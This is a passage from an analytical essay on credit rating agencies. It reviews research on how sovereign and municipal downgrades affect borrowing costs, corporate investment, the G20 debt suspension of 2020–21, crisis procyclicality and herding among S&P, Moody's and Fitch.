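An earlier version of the study, *Can Credit Rating Agencies Affect Election Outcomes?*, found that incumbents also did better in races for Congress and the presidency, although presidents don't issue city bonds. Cunha and colleagues suggest that voters don't distinguish between levels of government when they hear good news. The presidential result could also mean that upgraded counties were already moving towards incumbents for some other reason. But house prices and S&P's grades followed similar paths in both groups, and the published version's comparison of neighbours removes many regional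 differences. If the result is right, voters rewarded incumbents for upgrades that no politician controlled.

### From cities to states

As with cities, lenders to national governments probably respond to the grade itself, and those governments probably change their budgets when lenders respond. The effects are much less likely to be the same size.

Households owned half of all municipal bonds in 2010, compared with 19% of corporate and foreign bonds, and few of these households could have studied a school district's accounts. Large national governments borrow from professional investors, so an American town is more like a small country that few analysts follow.

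The recalibration also raised grades, whereas governments worry mostly about cuts. An upgrade forces nobody to sell, so the study of cities doesn't capture the effect of the mandates and index rules that can force investors to sell when a country loses investment grade. The recalibration took place during a slump, when many local governments were short of money and many workers were idle. Extra spending has a larger effect in those conditions than in a boom.

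The multiplier of 1.9 is even harder to apply to national governments. It comes from comparing counties that share a currency and a central bank. When a national government borrows and spends more, its central bank may raise interest rates and its exchange rate may move, and a comparison between counties can't capture either effect. Panel studies, which follow many countries over many years, are better suited to examining how national governments adjust their budgets to protect a grade, especially before elections.

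### Strong firms under a falling ceiling

Rating agencies seldom rate a firm above its government. For national governments, this practice, called the sovereign ceiling, provides something close to an experiment. Suppose the agencies cut Ardonia from BBB- to BB+. They will probably also downgrade a company rated BBB-, while a similar company rated BB keeps its rating. Both companies face the same recession and new taxes, and the first was stronger before the downgrade. If the first then cuts investment more than the second, its downgrade is the likely reason.

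*The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) applied this reasoning to non-financial companies. According to a summary by Gillum (2017) for the CFA Institute, the study used data on 80 countries from 1990 to 2013 and matched companies rated at or above their government with similar companies rated below it. After a sovereign downgrade, companies at the ceiling cut net investment by 8.9 percentage points, from an average of more than 26% of invested capital, while the others cut it by 2.6 points. New borrowing fell by 5.1% of assets at the ceiling and by 2.3% below it. Within six months, yields had risen by 61 basis points more for companies at the ceiling than for the others.

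The researchers checked whether companies at the ceiling might simply be the ones that depend most on the government, but neither state ownership nor being a "national champion" explained the result. They also looked at periods when governments were in fiscal trouble but kept their ratings. Companies at the ceiling and those below it invested and borrowed alike in those periods, which is the best evidence that the downgrade mattered and not the trouble behind it. The weak point is the small sample, with only 73 yearly observations of companies at the ceiling and 53 of companies below it, so a handful of firms could strongly influence the averages.

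*Bank Ratings and Lending Supply* (Adelino and Ferreira, 2014) provides a second test, using syndicated loans, which several banks make together, from 1982 to 2012. When S&P downgraded a government, banks rated at the sovereign ceiling lost 1.5 notches more than the comparison banks. Relative to those banks, they then made about 30% fewer loans and raised their loan spreads by 17 to 45 basis points. Their long-term and interbank funding also shrank by 3 to 5 percentage points of total funding, which suggests that they lent less because they could no longer borrow as easily.

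To test whether lending had also fallen because local companies wanted fewer loans, Adelino and Ferreira repeated the analysis using only borrowers in other countries, whose need for credit had little to do with the downgraded government. They found similar effects. Weak banks could also have caused their governments' downgrades, as in Ireland, but in banking crises without a sovereign downgrade, banks at the ceiling lent no less than other banks.

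*Mind the Sovereign Ceiling on Corporate Performance*, a study in the *Journal of Corporate Finance*, finds that the damage from a downgrade is concentrated in companies with little financial flexibility and in countries with less developed banking systems. The same downgrade may therefore harm a poor country more than a rich one.

These studies measure the gap between two groups of companies, not the total loss to a country. The comparison misses any harm that both groups share, and it overstates the damage if weaker companies pick up business that stronger ones give up. The agencies have also relaxed the ceiling since 1997, so the effects may be smaller today. Still, the studies show that a sovereign downgrade can reduce investment and lending even when nothing about the companies themselves justifies a lower rating.

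### The cost of losing investment grade

None of these designs measures how much more a national government itself pays to borrow when its rating falls below investment grade. Hanusch and colleagues estimated this increase for Treasury bills, short-term government debt of about three months, in 20 countries between 1998 and 2015.

Like Afonso and colleagues, they split a country's rating into the grade its economic figures would predict and the agencies' deviation from that grade. They then related the yield on the country's bills to both parts, the previous year's yield and the central bank's interest rate. They included separate terms for the first agency's cut below investment grade and the second agency's cut.

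The first cut was associated with a yield 138 basis points higher. The second was associated with a further 56, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Hanusch and colleagues suggest that investors expect the second cut once one agency has acted. A rise of 138 basis points would add $83 million to the cost of the $6 billion of new debt that Ardonia sells in a year, compared with $30 million in the earlier example.

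This estimate is much less reliable than those from the recalibration. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 23 to about 253 basis points. Only 11 of the countries had a first cut and 7 a second, and all the cuts came after the 2008 financial crisis, when interest rates in rich countries were unusually low.

A deeper problem with the design is that agencies cut Latvia, Greece and Brazil because something had gone wrong there, whereas Moody's recalibrated its municipal grades for reasons unrelated to the cities. Statistical controls remove only the bad news they measure, and a bank run or political crisis can raise yields in a year when growth and debt figures barely change. The data are annual, so they can't show whether yields rose before or after a cut in the same year. In most of the countries, yields had started to climb well before the downgrade, so the 138 basis points probably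 include some of the effect of the trouble that led to it.

Governments usually issue Treasury bills in their own currency, yet cuts to their own-currency ratings had no detectable effect, while cuts to their foreign-currency ratings did. The researchers think the sample may be too small to show the effect of own-currency cuts. Small samples can also produce spurious effects, so the 138 basis points are better treated as rough evidence that the threshold matters than as a precise measure of its effect. The study did not cover longer-term bonds, which could react more strongly because central bank rates influence them less.

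### The debt suspension of 2020–21

On 15 April 2020, a month after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic, the G20 offered 73 poor countries a pause in their debt payments, called the Debt Service Suspension Initiative (DSSI). It covered principal and interest due to other governments between May and December 2020, and the G20 later extended it to the end of 2021. Dozens of governments had to decide at the same time whether to take part, which they thought might lead to a downgrade.

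*Borrowing Costs after Sovereign Debt Relief* (Lang, Mihalyi and Presbitero, 2021) describes the terms of the suspension of debt payments. Under the original offer, a country had a year's grace and then three years to repay what it had deferred, at the original loan's interest rate. In return, it had to formally request the suspension, spend the money on the crisis, disclose its public debts and ask for IMF financing if it had no IMF programme already. The suspension was worth $11.5 billion in 2020 across all eligible countries, more than a fifth of the budget gap that the pandemic had caused.

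Many governments hesitated anyway. Kenya's treasury secretary, Ukur Yatani, said in May 2020, "We fear we might unnecessarily create a crisis." Kenya expected to need the bond market again soon, according to the consultancy Teneo. In September, S&P Global reported that Ghana and Kenya had both said they would not apply. *The G20 Debt Service Suspension Initiative*, a 2020 client note from the law firm White & Case, attributes part of governments' hesitation to fear of defaults and rating actions that could make later borrowing harder.

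#### What the agencies did

The fear had some basis, because the G20 had asked private lenders to offer comparable relief, and a bondholder who accepts late payment may lose money. S&P said that a pause from official lenders would not by itself count as a default, but that missed payments could in some cases. Moody's went further and put Ethiopia, Pakistan, Cameroon, Senegal and Ivory Coast on review for a downgrade after they joined, which led to a public clash with the UN, as BusinessDay reported.

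Moody's ended the reviews in August 2020 by confirming the ratings of the four African countries, according to Financial Afrik (2020). Orishas Finance reported that the agency still believed the suspension carried risks for private lenders, but judged that Cameroon's B2 rating already reflected them.

Governments made this decision during a wave of downgrades. The African Peer Review Mechanism (2020), an African Union body, counted eleven African countries downgraded in the first half of the year. Some of them, including Gabon and Tunisia, weren't eligible for the suspension, so a downgrade in those months is poor evidence that an agency was punishing a country for joining.

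Besides fear of the agencies, a small expected benefit was a reason to stay out. Of the 22 eligible countries that Fitch rated, only five stood to reduce their external financing needs for 2020 by 1% of GDP or more, according to figures published by Club of Mozambique. For the others, even a small risk to the rating could outweigh the benefit. Lang and colleagues also found that poorer countries and those with more debt service were more likely to join, as one would expect if governments weighed how much they would gain.

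#### What happened to spreads

Lang and colleagues studied the 18 eligible countries with usable bond data. Their average spread jumped from about 550 basis points in late February to almost 1,200 in early April. It then fell all summer, but so did the spreads of many ineligible countries as world markets recovered.

To separate the two, the researchers built a "synthetic control" for each country, a weighted average of ineligible countries that resembled it before the suspension began. Kenya's consists of 63% Egypt, 16% China, 13% Belize, 6% Ukraine and 2% Kazakhstan. The estimated effect on Kenya on any day is

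Kenya's spread − Σ w<sub>c</sub> × (spread of country c)

where the weights w<sub>c</sub> are zero or more and add up to one. A computer chooses them to match Kenya's growth, debt, budget balance and other economic figures for 2019, its COVID-19 cases, and its spread on four dates between February and early April 2020. If the match is good, the average shows roughly what Kenya's spread would have done without the suspension.

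The gap in spreads between the eligible countries and their controls was close to zero until 1 May, when the suspension began. It then widened quickly, to about 150 basis points for the median country and more than 200 on average. The spread did not rise relative to the control in any of the 18 countries.

Three further tests support the result. When the researchers pretended that the suspension had started a year earlier, they found no gap. They also found none for the median country when they treated 18 poor but ineligible countries as eligible. Ineligible countries that took emergency IMF loans in the same weeks split almost evenly between rises and falls, so the IMF money that came with the suspension probably explains little of the drop.

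The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. In a 2020 VoxEU column, the same researchers estimated the drop at about 300 basis points. A later method that also accounts for fixed differences between countries gives 180 basis points, with a wide margin of error.

In the IMF note *Has the DSSI Helped Lower Sovereign Spreads of Participating SSA Countries?*, Fuje, Ouattara and Tiffin (2021) repeated the exercise for sub-Saharan Africa alone. They then compared African countries that joined the DSSI with those that did not, leaving out Zambia, which had stopped paying its debts.

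| Comparison | Estimated change in spread | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible countries and synthetic controls (Lang and colleagues) | 180 basis points lower | 90% range from 351 lower to 10 lower |
| Eligible African countries and synthetic controls (Fuje and colleagues) | 212 lower | 90% range from 486 lower to 61 higher |
| Countries that joined and eligible countries that did not (Lang and colleagues) | About zero | Narrow range around zero |
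| African countries that joined and those that did not (Fuje and colleagues) | 37 to 43 lower | Not significant under some ways of calculating the error |

The most relevant comparison for Yatani's fear is between countries that joined and eligible countries that did not, because Kenya was already eligible and only had to decide whether to apply. Lang and colleagues found neither a penalty nor an extra reward for applying, whereas Fuje and colleagues found a modest extra reward. The IMF note's comparison group included countries such as South Africa and Gabon that could not have joined, so its estimate mixes the effect of joining with the effect of being eligible. The estimate also can't separate the effect of the suspension from that of the emergency IMF loans that the African participants took.

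Spreads fell just as far in countries that deferred nothing, which is odd if the suspension worked by leaving governments with more cash, as Lang and colleagues believe. The drop was about twice as large where the relief exceeded 0.5% of GDP, which fits their view, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Countries that stayed out could still join later, and investors may have valued that option.

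Another possible explanation is that by 1 May it had become clear that private lenders would not have to take part, which was good news for the bondholders of every eligible country. If bondholders had feared forced losses, however, spreads in eligible countries should have risen above those of their controls in late April, but the gap was still close to zero then.

#### Belief in a penalty

The case shows that a government can hold back from a policy because it expects a penalty, even when the penalty turns out to be small or absent. A government that stays out can learn this only by watching the countries that join first. By September 2020, 43 countries had joined, and Teneo observed that fears of downgrades had subsided enough for Kenya to reconsider. Kenya joined in November 2020 according to Lang and colleagues, or in January 2021 according to the IMF. In the region, 30 of the 37 eligible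 countries eventually took part.

The delay reduced how much governments deferred, though not hugely for most countries. Sub-Saharan African governments could have deferred an estimated $5.5 billion between May and December 2020 and actually deferred about $1.8 billion. Some of the difference came from late applications and some from governments that never applied, for whatever reason.

The absence of a penalty may have depended on how many countries joined. The G20 made the same offer to 73 countries on the same day, using lists drawn up before the pandemic, so a request revealed little about any one government's finances. Lang and colleagues caution that this may have reduced the stigma. A country that asked for a pause alone in an ordinary year might have alarmed its lenders. This is the third condition for lock-in, under which the penalty for departing falls as others depart. The evidence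 fits that condition but doesn't prove it, because nobody observed what penalty a lone applicant would have faced.

#### Relief from private lenders

The suspension excluded bondholders and may even have helped them, because each payment to an official lender that a government deferred left it with more money to pay private ones. Eligible countries owed private creditors about $13 billion between May and the end of 2020, according to an industry estimate that White & Case cite, compared with $11 billion owed to other governments. Lower spreads are therefore unsurprising, and they don't show how investors would react if they had to share the cost.

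The G20's next scheme, the Common Framework, did ask private creditors to take part in debt relief. Creditors could agree to reduce a country's debt as well as postpone payments, and Chad, Ethiopia and Zambia were the first to apply (S&P Global, 2021). Fitch cut Ethiopia's rating by two notches after the government signalled in January 2021 that it might use the scheme. Jan Friederich, Fitch's head of sovereign ratings for the Middle East and Africa, told Reuters, in an interview carried by Business Recorder, that other applicants would probably receive similar treatment. The only reason not to downgrade, he said, would be confidence that private bondholders would not be affected. Moody's was more cautious about acting early. According to Financial Afrik, the agency said that an application need not lead to losses for private creditors, but that the agency might put ratings on review as negotiations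 developed.

A sovereign rating covers debts to commercial lenders, so a plan to pay them less has to lower it. Fitch's cut was therefore not the kind of mistake governments had feared in 2020. The country might still be better off if a smaller debt makes it a safer borrower afterwards. But earlier research cited by Lang and colleagues found that larger creditor losses were followed by higher spreads and longer exclusion from bond markets, especially when creditors lost 40% or more. By the same measure, the 2020 suspension cost official lenders at most 10% and private lenders nothing.

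## Statistical tests of whether ratings amplify booms and crises

None of these natural experiments measures what a downgrade does to a government in the middle of a debt crisis, which is when critics say the agencies do the most harm. They argue that ratings are procyclical, meaning that agencies rate governments too generously in good times, which attracts lenders, and then downgrade them too far in bad times, which drives lenders away.

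To decide whether a cut went too far, economists need a grade to compare it with. The standard method is the split that Afonso and colleagues and Hanusch and colleagues used, between the rating that fundamentals predict and the agency's deviation from it, here called the residual. It turns the letters into numbers and fits a regression:

rating = a + b₁ × growth + b₂ × debt + b₃ × inflation + … + residual

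Suppose Ardonia's fundamentals predict a rating of BBB in a boom and BBB- in the slump that follows, but the agencies rate it BBB+ and then BB+. The residual, which is the actual rating minus the predicted one, goes from plus one notch to minus one, and the fundamentals account for only one of the three notches Ardonia lost. A procyclical agency would produce this pattern. To show that the pattern did harm, a study must also show that lenders responded to the residual and not only to the fundamentals.

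The weights b₁, b₂ and so on come from the agencies' own past grades, so the predicted rating is the one agencies would usually give a country with those figures, which may differ from the rating the country deserves.

### East Asia, 1997–98

The East Asian financial crisis began in Thailand in July 1997. Moody's had cut Thailand by one notch in April, but otherwise the agencies gave little warning. They then cut Indonesia, Korea and Thailand below investment grade within months.

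Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz (1999), in *The Procyclical Role of Rating Agencies*, used the regression method to argue that these cuts were excessive. They took the lowest Moody's rating in each year from 1989 to 1998 for 17 countries, mostly emerging markets, which gave 161 observations. They scored Aaa as 100 and subtracted five points for each notch below it. The fundamentals were income per head, growth, inflation, the budget deficit, the current account, external debt and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

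The agencies defended themselves in 1998 by saying that the Asian crisis was of a new kind. Earlier crises had started in public finances, they said, whereas Asian governments' finances were in order and the trouble lay with private borrowers, which the agencies' models did not yet cover. Fitch and Moody's said that short-term foreign debt deserved more attention. Ferri and colleagues therefore reran their model with short-term debt relative to the country's reserves instead of total external debt, and the results hardly changed.

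| Country | Moody's rating before the crisis | Predicted rating before the crisis | Moody's rating after the cuts | Predicted rating after the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | A1 | About A3 | Ba1 (six notches lower) | Still investment grade |
| Thailand | A2 | A3 or Baa1 | Ba1 (five lower) | Still investment grade |
| Malaysia | A1 | Close to the actual rating until 1996 | Baa2 (four lower) | Fell much less than the actual rating |
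| Indonesia | Baa3 | Close to the actual rating until 1997 | B3 (six lower) | Fell much less than the actual rating |

The evidence that agencies cut ratings excessively covers all four countries, but the evidence that ratings were generous before the crisis comes mainly from Korea and Thailand. Ferri and colleagues hypothesize that the agencies became harsh to repair their reputations after missing the crisis, but they don't test this.

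The predictions are also imprecise. The two versions of the model explain only 30% and 33% of the variation in ratings, so errors of a notch or two would not be unusual. The predicted rating also changes little when an economy collapses. Under the published coefficients, a fall in growth from 6% to -6% lowers it by less than four points, which is under one notch, while Korea's actual rating fell by 30 points.

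Timing makes the gap between actual and predicted ratings look even larger. The study compares each year's lowest rating with economic figures for the whole year. The agencies downgraded Korea in the last three months of 1997, too late for the crisis to show much in that year's growth. In 1998 the predicted ratings fell towards the actual ones. Ferri and colleagues think this may be a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the predicted ratings would also have fallen if Moody's had seen the recession coming before it showed in the annual figures.

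### Whether the cuts made the crisis worse

Ferri and colleagues also claim that the downgrades raised borrowing costs and caused foreign lending to dry up. A cut below investment grade could plausibly do this. They cite Moody's figures for October 1994, which show typical yields of 8% for Aaa bonds and only 9% for Baa3, the lowest investment grade, but 10% just two notches below that. Their direct evidence from the crisis is weaker. Spreads rose in Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand after the cuts, and earlier research had found that rating changes helped to predict spreads. Korea, the country with the clearest gap, had no bonds outstanding before the crisis, so they could not compare its spreads before and after the cuts.

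Mora re-examined the case in *Sovereign credit ratings* (2006). According to Kaminsky and Schmukler's *Emerging Market Instability* (2002), Mora agreed in a 2001 draft that ratings were procyclical but questioned whether they had raised the cost of borrowing or reduced the supply of credit. The published article is even more sceptical and describes ratings as sticky rather than procyclical. *The Role of Rating Agencies in Financial Crises*, based on case studies of the worst-hit countries, calls the accusation unconvincing and the usual statistical method unsuitable. It notes that most of the downgrades came shortly before the crisis ended, and some came after recovery had begun.

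These objections leave intact two parts of the original claim, that the agencies cut ratings late and by unusually large amounts, and that they had rated Korea and Thailand higher than their own past practice implied. Researchers dispute whether the cuts went too far, and nobody has shown that they deepened the crisis. A downgrade near the end of a crisis can't have caused the collapse, but it could slow the recovery by keeping out investors who are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds.

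### Downgrades that follow markets and cross borders

Kaminsky and Schmukler's own study leaves predicted ratings aside and looks at daily prices around 244 changes in ratings and outlooks. The changes cover 16 emerging markets between 1990 and mid-2000. A downgrade was associated with a rise of about 2% in the country's own spread, enough to take it from 500 basis points to 510. (The study calls this 2 percentage points, but it measures changes in the logarithm of the spread.)

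During crises, a country's spread also rose by 2.8% when another country in its region was downgraded, as much as when it was downgraded itself. Outside crises, any such spillover was too small to detect. A government can therefore pay more to borrow because an agency has downgraded its neighbour, and it can't remove that cost by changing its own policies.

Spreads usually began rising before the downgrade, by as much as 7% in the preceding ten days, and then stayed roughly level. Kaminsky and Schmukler conclude that agencies follow the market and reinforce investor sentiment, though they accept that investors may have seen the downgrades coming. Their data can't settle the question because no country publishes growth and debt figures daily. If agencies mostly repeat what investors already believe, that would also explain why the price changes are so small.

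Other studies of this kind disagree about which announcements matter. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Add to the Dynamics of Emerging Market Crises?* (Kräussl, 2003) describes one that found clear effects for upgrades but none for downgrades, and another that found an effect only when an agency put a country on review for a downgrade. Kräussl's own measure of market pressure, which combines exchange rates, interest rates and share prices, reacted more strongly to downgrades and negative outlooks than to good news, and less strongly to changes that investors had expected.

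*Sovereign Credit Ratings Before and After Financial Crises* (Reinhart 2002) tested over a longer period whether ratings warn of crises, using a sample of 46 to 62 countries, depending on the rater. Changes in Moody's or S&P ratings over a year did not help predict currency or banking crises one year later. The ratings published by the magazine *Institutional Investor* did little better. They signalled 29% of currency crises in advance, while the five best monthly indicators, which include the exchange rate and share prices, signalled 70% on average.

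The downgrades came after currency crises and mostly affected emerging markets, where Moody's ratings fell by an average of 12% in the following year, compared with less than 1% in developed countries. Reinhart argues that currency crises and defaults are closely linked in emerging markets, and that huge rescue packages were needed in the 1990s to avoid defaults. Rich countries can usually devalue their currencies without defaulting, so the difference in downgrades might be fair. But a forward-looking agency should then have downgraded emerging markets before their crises, unless it was counting on a rescue. Reinhart tentatively suggests that agencies watched the wrong figures. They gave much weight to the ratio of debt to exports, which predicts crises poorly, and little to liquidity or overvalued currencies.

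Even a downgrade of the right size is procyclical if it comes late, because lenders are already leaving. Corporate ratings may be different. *Are credit ratings procyclical?* (2003), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found little procyclicality in S&P's ratings of American firms, although new ratings and rating changes reacted too strongly to the business cycle.

### Southern Europe and Ireland, 2009–10

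Critics made the same accusation again when Portugal, Ireland, Greece and Spain, which traders called the PIGS, ran into trouble after the 2008 financial crisis. In *PIGS or Lambs?*, Gärtner, Griesbach and Jung (2011) used Fitch's ratings of 26 OECD countries from 1999 to 2010 to test whether the four had received lower grades than other countries with the same economic figures. They found no significant difference before 2009, but in 2009 and 2010 the four were rated 2.3 notches lower. The gap shrank to 1.3 notches when they allowed for permanent differences between countries.

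This model fits much better than the one for East Asia, with 80% of its predictions within one notch of the actual rating. However, the estimate of excessive cuts is based on only eight annual ratings, two for each country.

Gärtner and colleagues then split each rating into predicted and unexplained parts and found that both affected spreads. At the 50 basis points per notch that Afonso and colleagues found in the euro area, an unexplained cut of 2.3 notches would add about 115 basis points to a government's borrowing costs. Spreads may also influence ratings. In a test on weekly data, the researchers could reject this effect for only two of the four countries.

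The agencies generally defend their ratings as forecasts. Gärtner and colleagues concede that the cuts may have correctly anticipated what lay ahead, and that all four countries had serious problems of their own making. Their regression includes debt and deficits but not, for example, the losses that failing banks might later pass on to the government. Greece defaulted on its bonds in 2012, so with hindsight its 2010 grades look too high. The default doesn't fully clear the agencies, because a downgrade that helped to cause a default would also look correct afterwards.

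Url (2012), in *Rating Agencies*, looked for such a feedback loop in four countries on Europe's periphery between 1994 and 2011 and found no evidence that rising interest rates and downgrades reinforced each other. Changes in international investors' appetite for risk accounted for more than half of the variation in the gap between these countries' interest rates and those of a safe country. The two studies are compatible, since an unexplained downgrade can raise a government's borrowing costs once without setting off a spiral.

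### The pandemic

The pandemic suggests that rating agencies do not always overreact to bad news. S&P downgraded about 16% of the governments it rated in the first six months of the pandemic, compared with 25% in the six months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, even though the economic shock was larger. In October 2020 the IMF expected the world economy to shrink by 4.4% that year, compared with 0.1% in the 2008 financial crisis.

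In *Sovereign credit ratings during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2021) analysed 603 rating actions by the three large agencies between January 2020 and March 2021, including 99 downgrades of 48 countries. Infection and death rates had no direct effect on ratings, but the economic outlook and the government's response did. Agencies were more likely to downgrade countries that took stricter measures against the virus, while bond investors treated the same measures as good news.

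The agencies also largely kept to their timetables. EU rules make them announce the dates of their sovereign reviews a year ahead, though they may act sooner if circumstances change. Tran and colleagues found that each month since a country's last review raised the probability of a downgrade by 0.14%. The effect is small, but it should be zero if agencies reviewed countries whenever the news warranted it. The researchers attribute this to the stricter regulation that followed the 2008 crisis. Central banks and the IMF were also making it easier for governments to keep paying their debts, which may be another reason there were few downgrades.

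Late reviews still moved prices. Spreads rose an average of 71 basis points within a day of a negative outlook, so investors had not predicted from the published calendar when bad news was likely.

Rich governments entered this period with much more room to borrow than poor ones. Public debt in advanced economies rose to 123% of GDP, from an average of 90% over the previous two decades, while in emerging and developing countries it rose from 43% to 64%. An early study of 95 countries, summarised by Tran and colleagues, found that governments with low ratings announced smaller rescue packages and did so 1.7 days later on average. The ratings may not be the cause, because governments with low ratings usually also have weak public finances.

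A sovereign rating measures whether a government is likely to pay its debts, whoever is to blame for its difficulties. A country that loses its tourists to a pandemic, for example, has less money for its creditors. *Dancing to Their Tune*, a paper from the advocacy group Third World Network, objects that procyclical downgrades penalise developing countries for external shocks. This objection would be stronger if agencies cut those countries' ratings by more than their ability to pay had fallen, but the pandemic study does not test for that.

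### Downgrades and the worst growth outcomes

In *Sovereign credit rating downgrades and Growth-at-Risk*, Kladakis and Skouralis (2025) study how economies fare after a downgrade, especially how bad the worst outcomes become. Central banks use growth-at-risk to estimate the lower end of the range of likely growth. An ordinary regression estimates average growth given today's conditions, while a quantile regression can estimate the fifth percentile, the rate that growth should fall below only one time in twenty.

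The study covers 33 countries from 1990 to 2023. After a downgrade by Moody's, average growth over the next four quarters was 1.11 percentage points lower than current growth, credit, house prices and stock market volatility would predict. The fifth percentile of growth was 2.95 points lower, and the upper end of the distribution hardly changed. Suppose forecasters expect a country to grow by 2%, with a one-in-twenty chance of a contraction worse than 2%. After a downgrade, they should expect growth of about 0.9%, with a one-in-twenty chance of a contraction worse than about 5%.

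The fifth percentile fell by 1.9 points after a one-notch downgrade and by 4.8 points after a downgrade of two or more notches. The effect was greatest after six quarters and faded within about two years. Upgrades raised the fifth percentile by only 0.45 points, so by these estimates a government loses more from a downgrade than it gains when an agency reverses it.

Kladakis and Skouralis report that speculative-grade borrowers suffered most, but this result depends on the method. When they estimated one model for all countries, the fifth percentile fell by 3.2 points for speculative-grade countries and by 1.6 for the rest, although the second figure was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When they split the sample in two, the estimates were almost equal, at 1.5 and 1.6. Only 226 of the 3,188 observations come from speculative-grade countries, and the result is no longer significant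 without the rich ones, such as Greece and Portugal. The larger effect for weaker borrowers is therefore mostly another finding about the euro crisis and provides little evidence about poor countries.

The researchers also compared the years before and after countries tightened their regulation of rating agencies, which most did between 2009 and 2016. The new rules were meant to make ratings more transparent and reduce investors' reliance on them. Before the reforms, the fifth percentile fell by 5.0 points after a downgrade, compared with 2.0 points after the reforms. This suggests that lawmakers can weaken a score's influence. But much else changed in the same years, including central banks' readiness to buy government bonds, and the difference becomes less certain when the researchers account for events that affected all countries at once. The pandemic study suggests that the reforms also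 had a drawback, since fixed review dates may have made ratings slower to change.

Growth-at-risk is a forecasting tool, as Kladakis and Skouralis acknowledge, and a downgrade can predict a recession without causing it. To separate prediction from causation, they used how often large banks mentioned sovereign credit ratings in their annual reports. These mentions help predict later downgrades and, the researchers argue, have no other connection with growth. This is a strong assumption, because a bank is likely to write about its government's rating when it is worried about the economy.

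### What a residual can prove

A negative residual means an agency gave a country a lower grade than it usually gives countries with the same figures. The agency may have panicked, or it may have known something the regression leaves out. Suppose the regression predicts a BBB rating for Ardonia, but an analyst has learned that the country's largest state bank is close to failure and cuts the rating to BB+. The residual would be two notches below zero, the same as if the analyst had merely followed the market.

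A residual can also appear because an agency has learned something. After 1997 the agencies decided that short-term foreign debt was more dangerous than they had thought. A regression fitted to their earlier grades would show unexplained cuts for every country with a lot of such debt, even if the new view was right. A grade can also be unfair when its residual is zero. If an agency has always graded a group of countries too low, a regression fitted to its past grades will reproduce that bias in its predictions. Tests for bias by region have to deal with this problem.

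Later events give some further evidence. If an agency cut a rating too far, it should eventually raise it by more than the fundamentals improve. If it saw hidden risks, countries with negative residuals should default more often than others with the same figures. But sovereign defaults are rare, so the second test would need decades of data. It also can't separate defaults the agency foresaw from those its downgrades helped cause, as in Manso's model.

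Korea, where the gap was widest, shows how hard it is to tell whether a crisis rating was too low. Korea did not default on its government bonds, and the agencies raised its rating again after the crisis faded, which suggests that Ba1 was too low. But it also received one of the largest international rescues of the decade, and without that money Ba1 might have been too high.

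## Statistical tests of herding and bias among agencies

Comparing a doubtful grade with another agency's is a useful check only if the other agency reached its grade independently. The three large agencies seldom disagree by much. Loussouarn and Vasse (2025), in *Sovereign Credit Ratings in Developing Countries*, compared the agencies' average grades for six world regions at the end of 2023 and found them within two notches of each other in every region.

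Rating agencies may agree because they all read the same budgets and growth figures, so agreement alone doesn't show that they copy one another. Chen, Matousek and colleagues (2019), in *Do rating agencies exhibit herding behaviour?*, distinguish two explanations. Under intentional herding, an agency follows a rival because it trusts the rival's judgement more than its own, or because it would rather be wrong with others than alone. Under spurious herding, agencies with similar staff, methods and facts reach the same view independently. The difference matters for lock-in, since three agencies that copy each other give a government only one real score to appeal against. AI models trained on the same data would raise the same question.

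### How a lead-lag test works

A lead-lag test uses the timing of rating changes. In simplified form, a test of whether Fitch follows S&P estimates

change in Fitch's grade = a + b × Fitch's past changes + c × S&P's past changes + d × changes in fundamentals + error

If c is zero, knowing what S&P did last quarter doesn't help predict what Fitch will do next. If c is positive, Fitch tends to move in the same direction as S&P, but later. The researcher then swaps the two agencies and runs the test again. If c is positive in both tests, each agency follows the other some of the time.

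Suppose Ardonia's tax receipts collapse in January, S&P cuts its rating in March and Fitch cuts its own in June. Fitch may have copied S&P, or its committee may have met later and looked at the same tax figures. Controls for growth and debt won't distinguish these explanations if they leave out tax receipts. A test based on the timing of rating changes therefore shows which agency usually moves first, but not why the others follow.

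Chen and colleagues look for intentional herding by comparing the years before the 2008 financial crisis with the crisis years. They reason that if agencies copy each other deliberately, the amount of copying should change when conditions do. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a crisis also gives every agency more bad news to react to at once.

### Who follows whom

Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2010) used sovereign ratings from five agencies between 1994 and 2009 to study how a rating change by one agency alters the odds of a change by another. According to *First-mover disadvantage* (Klusak, Kraemer and Vu, 2022), Alsakka and ap Gwilym found S&P the most independent of the five and Fitch the least, while Moody's tended to lead in upgrades. The smaller Japanese agencies generally followed the larger ones, although they tended to downgrade before Moody's did.

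That study assumed that the agencies follow each other in the same way in every country. Chen and colleagues tested this assumption, rejected it, and ran separate tests for 35 countries. S&P led in most of them, but every agency followed the others in at least one country. Fitch led in more countries than Moody's, which surprised the researchers because Moody's has the stronger reputation.

The variation may arise partly because agencies know some countries better than others. Following a rival with better analysts may make a grade more accurate, but the two matching grades then reflect the judgement of one agency.

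Klusak and colleagues examined all three large agencies, using daily ratings of 102 governments from January 2000 to January 2019. They found 55 episodes in which all three downgraded a government within five years of each other, after at least five years of stable or rising grades. They also found 65 similar episodes of upgrades. S&P was usually first, especially with cuts from investment grade to junk, and Fitch tended to follow sooner than Moody's.

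The strict definition makes it more likely that the agencies were reacting to the same deterioration, though a country's circumstances can change a lot in five years. It also leaves out every case in which one agency cut a rating and the others never agreed, so the study shows the order in which agencies reach a consensus but not how often they fail to reach one.

### The cost of downgrading first

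Most governments pay for their ratings, and a government that resents a downgrade can cancel the contract. Turkey cancelled its contract with S&P in January 2013 after a series of cuts. S&P may then keep rating the government for free, or stop, as it did with Tunisia and Gabon.

Klusak and colleagues estimate that each notch S&P cut from a government's rating raised the agency's probability of losing that government's contract within three years by 2.4%. The number of governments S&P rated also fell by 1.2% relative to Moody's. The effects were stronger for small borrowers. An agency that loses a government's contract can also lose business from the country's companies, because agencies seldom rate companies without first rating their government.

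An agency that sees trouble coming can therefore publish a downgrade and risk losing the contract, or wait for a rival to downgrade first and take the blame. Klusak and colleagues compare this to a mousetrap that kills the first mouse and leaves the cheese for the next two. If every agency waited, warnings would come late, which would fit Reinhart's finding that downgrades tend to follow currency crises.

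But a financial incentive to delay downgrades doesn't prove that agencies delay them. S&P kept leading downgrades throughout the period, even though doing so cost it money. This may be because investors reward early warnings, or because the rules separating analysts from sales staff work. Moody's and Fitch could have been slower for reasons unrelated to money.

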